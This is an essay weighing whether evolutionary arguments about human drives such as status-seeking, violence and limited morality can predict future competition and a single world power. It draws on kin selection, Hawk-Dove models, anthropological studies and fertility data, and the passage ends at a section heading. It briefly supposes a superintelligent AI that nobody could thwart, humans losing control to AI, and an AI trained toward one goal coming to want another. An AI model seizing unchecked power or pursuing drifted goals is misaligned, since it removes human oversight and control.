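# Whether evolutionary reasoning about human drives can forecast competition and the emergence of a singleton

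## The forecast and the steps it depends on

Some writers try to predict the long-term future from evolutionary theory. Natural selection gave humans many of their motives, such as the desire for status, and some kind of selection may continue to act on our successors. The writers infer from these premises how future agents will compete and whether that competition will lead to a singleton, a single power in control of the world.

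Robin Hanson, an economist then at the California Institute of Technology, raised an early version of the question in April 1997 in *Evolved Preferences*, a short message to a public mailing list. He imagined a rich and powerful future civilisation and remarked that it would be a glorious place if people like us dominated it, since they would value what we value. He then asked whether our descendants will want what we want, or whether evolutionary pressure will change the mix of values among them. He expected a change, toward more patience and more caution than science-fiction heroes tend to show.

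The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep moving in directions we would welcome because it has produced ever more complex and knowledgeable creatures so far. Bostrom described, but did not predict, futures in which competition eliminates leisure, or even consciousness, because neither gives an advantage. He argued that if evolution leads to such a future by default, only a singleton could change its course. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005) he defined the term more fully and said he thought one would probably form. Evolutionary reasoning bears differently on whether the world needs a singleton and whether it will get one.

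### Fitness and drives

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common because their bearers leave more or fewer descendants. Counting an animal's own young is not enough to predict which traits will spread, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how to include them. An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on the spread of its genes: its own offspring, plus its effects on the offspring of relatives, weighted by relatedness. The weight, r, is one for a clone, one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling and one eighth for a cousin. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a costly act of help when

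rB > C

where B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains and C is the number the helper gives up.

Some male wild turkeys court females in coalitions of two to four, in which only the dominant male mates. Tough Little Birds' *Featured paper* (2012) works through the figures from A. H. Krakauer's 2005 field study. Dominant males fathered an average of 6.1 more chicks than males who displayed alone. Lone males fathered only 0.9, so a helper gives up about that many. Sibly and Curnow (2017), in *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold*, give the birds' relatedness as 0.42, slightly below that of full brothers. Multiplying 0.42 by 6.1 gives an rB of about 2.6, well above 0.9, so a helper passes on more of his genes by helping his relative court than by courting alone.

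Inclusive fitness is easy to miscalculate. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show that if we credit each animal with both the help it gives and the help it gets, selection seems to favor altruism between full siblings whenever B exceeds C, when in fact half of B must exceed C. Counting each offspring only once, credited to the animal whose action was responsible for it, avoids this error.

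The rule, in its most general form, also doesn't forecast anything. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, likens it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if that candidate gets more than 269 votes in the electoral college. This is true, and a breakdown by state helps to organise explanations of the result, but nobody could use it to predict the winner. Narrower versions of the rule do yield predictions, but they require stronger assumptions.

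The costs and benefits also depend on the environment. In a review of field tests, *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, Bourke (2014) found ten cases in which helpers had fewer offspring of their own because they helped. Hamilton's rule held in five of these cases, held only in some years or group sizes in three, gave a neutral result in one, and failed in one. In one wasp species, females who joined another's nest benefited in small groups in 1978 but did not benefit in groups of any size in 1977, a drought year. A claim that selection favours cooperation or aggression is therefore incomplete without a place and time.

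An evolved drive is a motive that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. Very few people want to maximise their inclusive fitness as such. In a follow-up message, *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson suggested that this is because the aim of dominating the population in the long run has so far been too abstract for genes to code for, so evolution has instead produced more direct values that served it. Wild and West accordingly treat the idea that organisms look as if designed to maximise fitness as a useful approximation. When conditions change, these values may stop serving fitness, so a person can succeed in gaining status and still leave no descendants.

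### What would count as a singleton

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He uses it for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

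Many arrangements would count as a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody else could thwart its plans. A moral code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment might also become one. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate the conduct of the whole society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even if it has no capital, army or head of state. The inhabitants of a singleton could still pursue quite different goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do.

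A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Every form of singleton can solve global coordination problems, for example by stopping an arms race that every participant would prefer to avoid.

This broad definition of a singleton makes it harder to argue from competitive drives. Rivalry among ambitious agents might explain how a dictatorship comes to rule the world, but it is a much less natural explanation for a moral code that spreads because people find it useful. Evidence for one route to a singleton is often poor evidence for another, so a forecast that doesn't specify the form is hard to check.

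The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls its truth an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not", which commits him only to a probability above one half. The hypothesis has no deadline, so a thousand years without a singleton would not refute it.

Bostrom bases his opinion partly on the historical trend toward larger political units. He also mentions technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection, which could make central control easier, though he concedes that cryptography may make it harder. One agency might get so far ahead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology that it could stop the others from catching up. Or a catastrophe might persuade people to unite, much as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Human drives hardly figure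 in this reasoning, so it is a mistake to cite his opinion as the result of an argument from human nature. Selection comes in indirectly, as one of the dangers that people might want a singleton to control.

### Past selection and continuing selection

Evolution can support a forecast in two ways. The backward-looking argument goes from past selection to agents' current drives, and from those drives to what the agents will do. The forward-looking argument goes from continuing selection to the drives of future agents. Hanson's 1997 message drew on an economics paper for each. For the backward-looking argument, Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart tried to work out how selection in our tribal past set people's patience by age and sex, and found that young men discount the future heavily. For the forward-looking one, Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors would do best under asexual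 reproduction, where each passes on its own traits undiluted.

The backward-looking argument can fail while the forward-looking one stands. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and most men have no such wish. So a forecaster who asks what would maximise a person's fitness today, and expects the person to do it, will usually be wrong. Yet if technology and society somehow stayed as they are, Bostrom thinks, our species would probably evolve preferences that fit modern conditions better, perhaps a direct desire for reproductive success or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Selection would still be at work on the very people whose behaviour it currently fails to predict. (The damage to the backward-looking argument is also less than total. Old drives may go on moving people after they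 have stopped paying in offspring, and a forecaster who reasons from the drives themselves can allow for that.)

If artificial agents with no human ancestry came to make most decisions, the history of human status-seeking might not help much in predicting their behavior. But if they copied themselves with variations, and some variants spread faster than others, selection would act on them as it acted on us.

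The forward-looking argument can also fail while people's inherited drives remain. Selection needs heritable variation and differences in reproduction, and future agents might remove either. Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes could make copying errors negligible, though he doubts that exact copying would be enough to stop selection, since agents may still change as they learn and grow. If some authority did stop selection, the forward-looking argument would no longer apply, but the humans in power would have the same drives as before. Similarly, if people settle a struggle for control within a few decades, human genes will have too little time to change much, and the contenders will act on the motives they inherited.

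Competition can also shape the future without altering anyone's motives. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025), Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition can do this by fixing a set of practices in place indefinitely, whatever people think of them, or by changing what the actors value. Changed values are harder to undo, because even if someone later gets the chance to stop competing and choose, competition will already have influenced the choice.

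### From ancestors to a single winner

A forecast that starts with human ancestors and ends with a single power ruling a world of people and machines depends on up to six steps.

1. Infer the drives. The forecaster has to say which motives selection produced, under conditions that nobody now alive observed.
2. Check that they still operate. A drive may persist after it has ceased to raise fitness, or modern life may give it a different outlet.
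3. Move from individuals to groups. States and firms act through institutions, and a state full of people who want status need not behave like a person who wants status.
4. Decide whether artificial agents share the drives. They might acquire them from us, lack them altogether, or seek power for reasons that owe nothing to human evolution.
5. Decide what continued selection favours. This requires a view of what future agents will compete over, how they will reproduce, and how faithfully they will pass on their values.
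6. Decide whether competition ends in one winner. It may instead go on among several powers that none can subdue, which is called a multipolar outcome; a unipolar outcome is one that a single dominant power shapes.

Few forecasts need all of these steps. Someone who argues only from continuing selection can ignore the ancestral environment and start with what future conditions will favour, while someone who argues from human nature and expects the outcome to be settled soon can leave out continued selection. Both must still address whether there will be one winner, because a drive to dominate, however strong and widely shared, gives every contender a reason to try but does not show that any of them will succeed.

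Each step can look reasonable and the forecast still be weak. Take the argument from human nature, which uses every step on the list except continued selection. Suppose a forecaster gives each of its five steps a probability of 0.8, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability that they all hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The forecaster was fairly confident at every point and should nonetheless expect the argument to break somewhere. The assumption about earlier steps is important. If two steps tend to stand or fall together, then accepting one should raise the probability of the other, and multiplying separate first impressions would make the argument look weaker than it is.

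One in three is the probability that every step in this argument holds, not the probability of a singleton. A singleton might still emerge for other reasons if a step fails. For example, if states turn out not to behave like ambitious individuals, a singleton might still come about by treaty or through an unplanned technical lead.

The same arithmetic can be used against the view that competition poses no long-term problem. Assadi considers three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. The probability that all three will be absent is the probability of no world government, times the probability of no strong coordination given no world government, times the probability of no strong defensive advantage given that both of the others are absent. If nothing else could prevent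 an evolutionary future, and humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI first, one cannot consistently give that future a lower probability than this product. Assadi recommends no particular figures, but anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will be met.

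## Inferring competitive drives from ancestral selection

A forecaster who argues from human nature must first work out which motives selection gave our ancestors. Motives leave no fossils, so the evidence is indirect. Evolutionary psychologists start from a problem that ancestors faced repeatedly, such as finding food or dealing with a rival. They work out which response would have left the most descendants and predict a motive or habit of mind that would produce it. Then they test the prediction on living people, with data they didn't use to form it.

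Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, illustrate the method with a study of visual attention. Hunter-gatherers had to keep track of animals, which could be dangerous or good to eat and could move at any moment. If selection built a habit of monitoring animals, people should still have it, even in cities, where it is rarely useful. The rival explanation is that people learn to monitor whatever matters in their own lives, such as cars when they cross a road. In 2007 Joshua New and colleagues showed people two rapidly alternating photographs of a scene, identical except for one detail, and asked them to find the difference. People noticed changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to vehicles, the reverse of what the learning explanation implies.

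The test works because animals mattered more to our ancestors than they do to us, and vehicles did not matter to them at all. It would not work for status, which was useful then and still is, so a person who craves status may have inherited the craving or may have learned that status is useful. Most of the evidence on competitive drives therefore concerns whether high-ranking or violent men had more children. Those studies test a premise of the inference, but not whether the motive exists or whether people inherit it.

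*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) adds a statistical reason to Hanson's explanation of why people have more direct aims than leaving descendants. A person has too few children to learn from experience which choices produce more. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these odds. Someone who tries each once, keeps whichever did better and flips a coin after a tie will settle on B, the worse option, a third of the time. Someone born with a liking for A avoids this mistake. The same reasoning would apply to an inborn liking for rank if rank reliably led to more offspring in the past.

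### Hawks, Doves and owners

The standard model of what selection favours in a contest is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals compete for a prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove makes a show of strength and retreats if the other attacks. In this example, the prize adds 40 units of fitness and an injury subtracts 100.

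When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 40 or losing 100, an average of −30. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole 40 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves each win half the time without injury, for an average of 20. If p is the share of Hawks in the population, the average payoffs are

Hawk: −30p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 70p

Dove: 0p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 20p

The two are equal when p = 0.4. If a tenth of the animals are Hawks, a Hawk averages 33 and a Dove 18, so Hawks spread. If seven tenths are Hawks, a Hawk averages −9 and a Dove 6, so Hawks decline. The population therefore settles at 40 percent Hawk. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a type depends on how common it is. The notes in Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* give the stable share of Hawks as V/C, the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, whenever C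 is greater than V.

At that point every animal averages 12. In a population of only Doves each would average 20, but that population cannot last, because a single Hawk would collect 40 from every encounter. Selection here leaves every animal worse off than it could be, and none can gain by changing its behavior alone.

The result could mean that four in ten animals are born fighters or that every animal fights in 40 percent of its encounters. It also depends heavily on the values assigned to the prize and to injury. If the penalty for injury is 50 instead of 100, the stable share of Hawks doubles to 80 percent and the average payoff falls to 4. If the prize is worth more than the penalty, every animal fights. Forecasting competition with the model therefore requires estimates of the prizes and penalties that the contenders will face, which evolutionary theory does not supply.

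Now let some animals follow the rule "fight only if you are the owner". They act as Hawks when they hold the prize and as Doves when they arrive second. Suppose each animal is the owner half the time. The average payoffs to the animal on the left are then:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against an owner-fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 | 5 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Fights only if owner | −15 | 30 | 20 |

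In the old mixture of 40 percent Hawks and 60 percent Doves, a newcomer with this rule averages 0.4 × (−15) + 0.6 × 30 = 12, the same as the others. But it gets 20 when it meets another of its kind, while the Hawks and Doves average only 8 against it, so the rule spreads once a few animals have it. When all of them have it, they no longer fight, and they average 20, as they would if all were Doves. A Hawk would average only 5 against them and a Dove 10, so neither could spread again.

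Maynard Smith called this strategy Bourgeois. Ownership could settle a contest even if owners fought no better than intruders. But the opposite rule, "fight only if you are the intruder", does just as well. The lecture notes in the University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) prove that both rules are stable whenever the prize is worth less than the cost of fighting, and mention a social spider that follows the second. Such cases are rare, which *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* takes as a sign that the classical model omits some biological detail. Maynard Smith's chapter *Asymmetric games*, first published in 1982, assumes that both animals know for certain which of them is the owner. If intruders sometimes wrongly believe that they are owners, respect for ownership is stable under a wider range of conditions.

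In this model, selection favours conditional strategies, in which an animal fights in some roles and gives way in others, over any fixed level of aggression. So even if our ancestors competed and selection rewarded the winners, it does not follow that people have a standing urge to dominate, because their drive to compete may depend on the situation.

The game describes behaviour, and an animal that gives way may still want the prize. It holds back because a fight could harm it. A very large lead over every rival might remove that danger, and the same rule that kept the peace among equals would then favour attack. Conditional strategies are therefore a good reason to doubt that evenly matched powers will fight to the finish, but a much weaker reason to expect restraint from a power that could win with little loss.

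### Status and reproduction

A liking for rank could have evolved if men of high rank had more surviving children. Most of the research concerns men, and women's reasons for pursuing status may differ. The largest test is a meta-analysis by von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, which pooled 288 results from 46 studies. They chose nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. They counted physical formidability, hunting ability, wealth and political influence as signs of status, and measured reproductive success by wives, births, surviving children and similar outcomes.

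Status and reproduction were positively associated among men, with an overall effect of 0.19 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.31). Interpreted as a correlation, this means that status accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in men's reproduction. That is a small effect in one lifetime, but a small advantage can have a large effect over thousands of generations if the trait behind it is heritable.

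Among other male primates the effect was 0.80. The paper's abstract describes both figures as ordinary correlations, but in the results they are on a transformed scale, Fisher's z, where 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The primate studies also measured only mating success, not surviving young. Even allowing for both points, rank brings human males much less reproductive benefit than it brings other male primates. An argument that infers human ambition directly from chimpanzee or baboon politics does not account for this difference.

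Von Rueden and Jaeggi also found that the effect of status on reproduction did not differ significantly between foragers (0.18), gardeners (0.17), farmers (0.18) and herders (0.29). Many anthropologists would have predicted that status mattered little to reproduction until farming and herding created wealth to inherit, because mobile foragers tend to be fairly equal. The finding gives some support to the view that status-seeking is older than agriculture, though living foragers are not our ancestors and may occupy poorer land.

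The meta-analysis gives less support to a drive for domination in particular. Anthropologists distinguish dominance, the ability to impose costs on others, from prestige, the respect that people freely give to someone who is skilled or generous. The effect of status was about the same whether the researchers had measured a man's strength, his hunting, his wealth or his influence. Among the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, men who could win a physical confrontation had more children within marriage than other men of their age, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. So did men with prestige, and their children were also less likely to die. Selection could thus have rewarded a man for being useful to his neighbours as much as for being able to beat them. (Strength does seem to count for something: Lidborg et al., in *A meta-analysis of the association between male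 dimorphism and fitness outcomes*, found that of the masculine traits they tested, only strength and muscularity mattered for men's mating and reproduction across cultures.)

Societies also partly determine the reproductive benefit of rank through their marriage rules. The link between status and surviving children was about a third weaker in monogamous societies than in polygynous ones. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which compares 90 human populations, finds that reproductive inequality varies little with how people get their food, and gives social norms favouring monogamy as a likely reason.

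It is also unclear how far selection could act on ambition itself. Von Rueden and Jaeggi point out that the lineages of high-status men did not always do better over time, since mutation and sexual recombination break up the gene combinations that made them successful. They suggest that people may instead adjust their pursuit of status to their own strength or intelligence. This would be the kind of conditional strategy the Hawk-Dove game predicts, with boldness depending on the chance of success.

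### Killers and their children

Violence is the most direct form of competition, and the best-known evidence that it helped men reproduce comes from the Yanomamo, a people who live by hunting and gardening on the border of Venezuela and Brazil. Napoleon Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988) covers twelve villages with 1,394 inhabitants, where violence caused about 30 percent of deaths among adult men. A Yanomamo man who takes part in a killing goes through a purification ritual and becomes an *unokai*. The 137 living unokais had an average of 4.91 children and 1.63 wives, compared with 1.59 children and 0.63 wives for the other 243 men.

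These averages make killers look three times as fertile as other men, and people have often repeated the comparison in that form. Chagnon himself later described it as a comparison between men of the same age. As the anthropologist Ferguson (2015), in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, points out, it is nothing of the kind. More than half of the killers were over 40, while a third of the other men were under 25 and had barely begun to have children. Chagnon's own breakdown by estimated age gives a different picture:

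| Age | Killers | Their average number of children | Other men | Their average number of children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.83 | 61 | 2.02 | 1.4 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 6.99 | 46 | 4.19 | 1.7 |

Men who had not killed averaged 1.59 children, but they would average about 3.0 if they had the same mix of ages as the killers. Ferguson excludes the five killers under 25 and estimates that killers had 61 percent more children than other men.

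Ferguson thinks even this is an illusion. All the village headmen were killers, and headmen in Amazonia usually have several wives whether or not they kill. Within each age band, older men are more likely to have killed and to have had more children. The anthropologist Douglas Fry estimated that correcting for these two effects removes between 56 and 104 percent of the advantage. Ferguson takes 80 percent as a middle value, which leaves an advantage of about 13 percent. In addition, Chagnon's table includes only living fathers. If killing makes a man a target, the table omits killers who died young and had few children.

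The correction for age is simple arithmetic, and the threefold figure should be dropped. Whether to exclude headmen is harder to settle. When Chagnon recalculated without the 13 headmen, the advantage remained statistically significant except among men aged 31 to 40. But removing them may be a mistake. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*, a blog post that partly defends him, argues that if a man must kill to become a headman, his extra wives are part of what killing gained him, and excluding headmen hides the effect. Nobody has shown which way the causation runs. Fry's range is so wide that a middle value drawn from it, such as Ferguson's 13 percent, means very little.

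The evidence conflicts on whether killers tend to die early. Chagnon looked at fifteen recent killings and judged that few of the victims had been killers, since four were female and nine were males under 30. Ferguson found that six of eight identified war leaders died in war, and cites the Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa, who recalls that raiders tried above all to strike men who had already killed. Settling the question would require complete life histories of both the men who died and those who survived. Researchers also disagree about who belongs in the comparison. Albert, in *On Yanomami Warfare*, questions whether "killer" is a fair description of an unokai, and Ferguson notes that a man may undergo the ritual for shooting an arrow into a corpse.

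Chagnon presented the Yanomamo as an example of life before states. Ferguson objects that slave raids, epidemics and competition for steel tools had transformed their society long before anyone studied it, and argues that access to those tools explains who attacked whom. Traditions of Conflict rejects the claim that Western goods explain essentially all of the fighting, since people on every continent have raided for revenge and for wives, but accepts that the goods probably made it worse.

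Among the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest homicide rate of any society known to anthropology, more aggressive men did not have more wives or children, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. Stephen Beckerman and colleagues reported this in *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009), after interviewing 121 elders and compiling the raiding histories of 95 warriors. The researchers think the timing of raids may explain why the result differs from that for the Yanomamo. According to Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl*, Yanomamo wars had peaceful intervals in which a successful warrior could marry and raise a family, while the Waorani had no such intervals and would kill over grievances from their grandparents' time. When outsiders first made peaceful contact in 1958, the Waorani were on their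 way to wiping themselves out.

Among the Nyangatom, herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan, custom also affects how much a man gains from raiding. A man needs more than 30 cattle to marry, and young men raid their neighbours for livestock. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham found that among 91 younger men, those who raided more had no more wives or children than the rest. Among 29 elders, the 11 whom other old men remembered as prolific raiders had more of both. The benefit may come late because young raiders have to give most of their captured animals to older relatives and can claim a return only years later. But the comparison again leaves out the men who died, and elders may be more likely to remember a man as a prolific raider if he has many wives and a large herd.

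Violence has probably increased the number of children some men had in some societies and reduced it in others. Under such conditions, selection could well favour men who can tell when fighting would benefit them, but would be unlikely to favour men who fight regardless of circumstances. The men it favoured would be dangerous when they stood to gain from violence.

### Coalitions and partial morality

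In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that mobile foragers remain equal, even though some men try to take control, because the rest of the group act together to stop them. They begin with gossip, criticism and ridicule. If that fails, they disobey the man or move away from him, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates its strongest individual.

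He thought that human nature includes both a tendency to dominate and a resentment of being dominated. Someone who cannot be the master would rather there were none. On this view, the drive that produces contenders for supreme power also produces the coalitions that oppose them, so its strength alone does not tell a forecaster which side will win. The balance can shift with circumstances. Von Rueden and Jaeggi, who list such coalitions among the possible reasons why rank pays men less than it pays other primates, also describe settled foragers on the west coast of North America who lived at high density, recognised chiefs and had more polygynous marriages. Where people can easily leave and nobody can fence off the food, a bully has little to offer or withhold. A salmon run that one family controls changes that. (The same ability to combine can also serve against outsiders, and the biologist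 Richard Alexander thought that rivalry between groups drove much of human social evolution.)

Boehm's ethnographic evidence can show how living groups behave, but not that selection produced the resentment. Mathematical models can be used to work out which preferences would survive if selection acted on all possible ones. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull did this in *Homo Moralis* (2013). In their model, people meet in pairs and play a game whose material payoffs determine how fast each type of preference spreads. Neither player knows the other's preferences. People with the same preferences may meet more often than they would by chance, for example because relatives live near one another.

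One might expect pure self-interest to win. Alger and Weibull proved that it does so only when people meet entirely at random. Otherwise the stable preference has two parts:

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here x is my action, y is the other person's action, and π is my material payoff. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff I would get if the other person acted as I do, which resembles Kant's test of acting only on a rule that everyone could follow. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. Its stable value equals the degree to which people with the same preferences meet more often than chance, which is 0 under random meeting and one half for siblings who each inherit their preferences from one parent or the other.

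The Hawk-Dove game shows how much difference this makes. With a prize of 40 and an injury cost of 100, players who can choose any probability of fighting settle at

0.4 × (1 − κ) / (1 + κ)

With κ = 0 this gives the familiar 40 percent. They fight 24 percent of the time with κ = 0.25 and about 13 percent with κ = 0.5. The average payoff rises from 12 at κ = 0 to about 19 at κ = 0.5, so limited morality is enough to prevent most of the loss from fighting.

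The theorem undermines the common assumption that natural selection must favour selfish people, and it does not rely on anyone sacrificing themselves for the group. But the conclusion holds only under the model's conditions. If people could see one another's preferences, a reputation for stubbornness might be an advantage, and other preferences could become stable. We also don't know what κ was for our ancestors, and it may have varied between kinds of encounter. It would be close to zero between strangers who were unlikely to share a type, and the preferences that evolved for such encounters would be nearly selfish. Forecasters therefore cannot infer from the theorem alone how the leaders of rival powers will treat each other.

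### Stories fitted after the fact

Critics have long complained that evolutionary accounts of behaviour are too easy to produce, because whether people compete or cooperate, one can say that selection favoured it. Psychologists made this mistake early in the twentieth century, when they explained conduct by naming an instinct for it. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* mention that episode as a warning to economists, who can just as easily explain a behaviour by building it into an evolutionary model. The slides express the hope that having to find an evolutionary foundation will constrain theorists, since some behaviours should be harder to derive than others.

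Research on violence shows how an evolutionary theory can be adjusted to fit a contrary result. The finding that Yanomamo killers had more children supported the theory that men fight for reproductive advantage. Waorani killers had fewer, and researchers kept the theory by adding that raids must leave time to raise a family. The addition is plausible, but they made it after seeing the result, so the Waorani data cannot also count as evidence for it.

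Defenders reply that some evolutionary hypotheses yield risky predictions, which could easily have been wrong and which nobody had other reason to make. The experiment with animals and vehicles tested one. Robson and Robalino describe another, on attitudes to risk. Suppose each parent has an even chance of having one child or three. If the chances are independent, a large population doubles every generation and so quadruples over two. If everyone shares the same luck, the population only triples over one good generation and one bad one. Types that avoid shared risks will outgrow types that are indifferent to them, even when each person faces the same odds. Ordinary economic theory gives people no reason to care whether others share their luck. In experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in 2024, people treated the two kinds of risk differently, even when they shared the outcome only with others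 in the laboratory.

This is a success for the method, but the difference between the two kinds of risk disappears in some versions of the model, where births and deaths can come at any time and do not depend on age. The success is also evidence only for a hypothesis about risk, and does not make a hypothesis about domination any more likely.

Predictions about competition have done less well. Glowacki and Wrangham tested four: that younger men who raided more would have more wives and children, that the same would be true of elders who had raided a lot, that it would be true of leaders of large battle raids, and that men whose families could least help them marry would raid most. Only the prediction about elders held. The expectation that farming would strengthen the link between status and reproduction also failed in von Rueden and Jaeggi's data. The researchers deserve credit for testing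 claims that could fail, but these failures are a reason for modesty about step one of the forecast, since the people who know these societies best often predict wrongly who will gain from competing.

The explanation based on lulls between raids could yield a risky prediction. Researchers would have to record the intervals between raids in societies that nobody has yet examined this way, use only those intervals to predict where warriors will have larger families, and only then count the children, including those of warriors who died.

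## Testing whether evolved drives still track reproductive success

Even if selection gave our ancestors a drive for status and a readiness to fight when fighting helped them reproduce, most of the conditions that produced those drives are gone. A forecaster could assume that people still do whatever spreads their genes, or only that they still want what their ancestors wanted. For most of human history, the two assumptions would have produced similar predictions, but today those predictions often conflict.

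### Fitness maximisers and adaptation executors

The anthropologist Donald Symons, along with Cosmides and Tooby, argued around 1990 that people are adaptation executors, meaning that they act on their evolved drives whether or not those drives still raise their fitness. A fitness maximiser would instead work out which option would do most to spread its genes, and take it. On their view, counting someone's children today is a poor test of whether a motive is an adaptation, because the motive only had to raise fitness in the past. Mismatch occurs when a drive survives after a changed environment has broken its link with fitness.

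Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives a historical reason for the difference in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan. They could not foresee that fat eaten now would carry them through the winter, so selection made fat taste good. When our ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to get more of what they already liked. Selection could not quickly rebuild the brain to replace those likings with one explicit aim. Yudkowsky accepts that a pure fitness maximiser is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no young, and it would give up sweets once they became bad for it.

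Bostrom's example of the sperm bank shows how far most men are from maximising their reproductive success. The usual objection, that donating is difficult, helps to explain why few men donate, but not why so few apply. Martin Randall, in a comment on So8res (2022), *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, put acceptance rates at 1 to 10 percent and pointed out that donors have to abstain from orgasm between visits. Another commenter noted that the banks pay donors, whereas men who were fitness maximisers would pay the banks. Bostrom describes human nature as being in "an evolutionary disequilibrium", and adds that couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any extra ones alive.

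So8res is the username of Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who wrote the essay after people objected to his claim that humans do not maximise inclusive fitness. He asks readers to imagine that someone offers to remove their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and replace it with reasoning that does more for their fitness. A fitness maximiser would accept at once. It would also agree to die if the killer promised to use its atoms to spread its genes. Soares grants that people love their children, but doubts that they would love them less if the children somehow stopped having genomes. (He cares about the question because some researchers think an AI trained toward one goal may likewise end up wanting something else.)

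These thought experiments depend on people knowing what they want. In *Future Fertility*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes women who expected not to want children but badly wanted them about a decade later. He thinks evolution designed us to express different genes at different ages, so introspection is a poor guide to our later wishes. What people do over a whole lifetime is better evidence than what they say they would refuse, and demographers have a great deal of data on it.

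### The fall in fertility

If people maximised fitness, they would have turned much of the wealth of the last two centuries into children. Instead, the global total fertility rate has fallen. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if she went through life at the current birth rate for each age. It was above five in the 1960s, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 now. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, or somewhat more where many girls die before adulthood. More than two-thirds of people live in countries below that level.

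Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, judge that humanity as a whole is probably also below replacement as of 2026, for the first time ever. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists slightly higher estimates of global fertility from three organisations (2.2, 2.25 and 2.29 births per woman) and explains that many countries keep incomplete birth records. The uncertainty is too small to affect the argument here.

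APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026) reports that Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.87 in 2025. The decline extends beyond rich countries. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, notes that fertility is now lower in Thailand than in Europe, and lower in Mexico City, Bogotá and Santiago than in Tokyo. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found downward national trends in 219 of them, with none levelling off.

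*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several evolutionary explanations for low fertility in a table. One, adaptive lag, is that sex used to lead to children without any choice, so selection never shaped people to choose the best family size, and contraception has now separated sex from having children. Another is that parents evolved to invest in their children's skills. In a modern labour market there is almost no limit to how much schooling a child can use, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Both treat low fertility as a by-product of evolved drives in modern conditions.

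Small families do not by themselves prove mismatch, however. A parent who has fewer children may raise more who survive and prosper, and so have more great-grandchildren. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* describes why this trade-off might be sharper in modern societies: children no longer contribute to the household's income, relatives live too far away to help, and spending on a child is less likely to be wasted in a safer world. Anyone who defends the idea that people maximise fitness will probably argue along these lines, and researchers can check the claim about later generations.

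### Wealth, status and later generations

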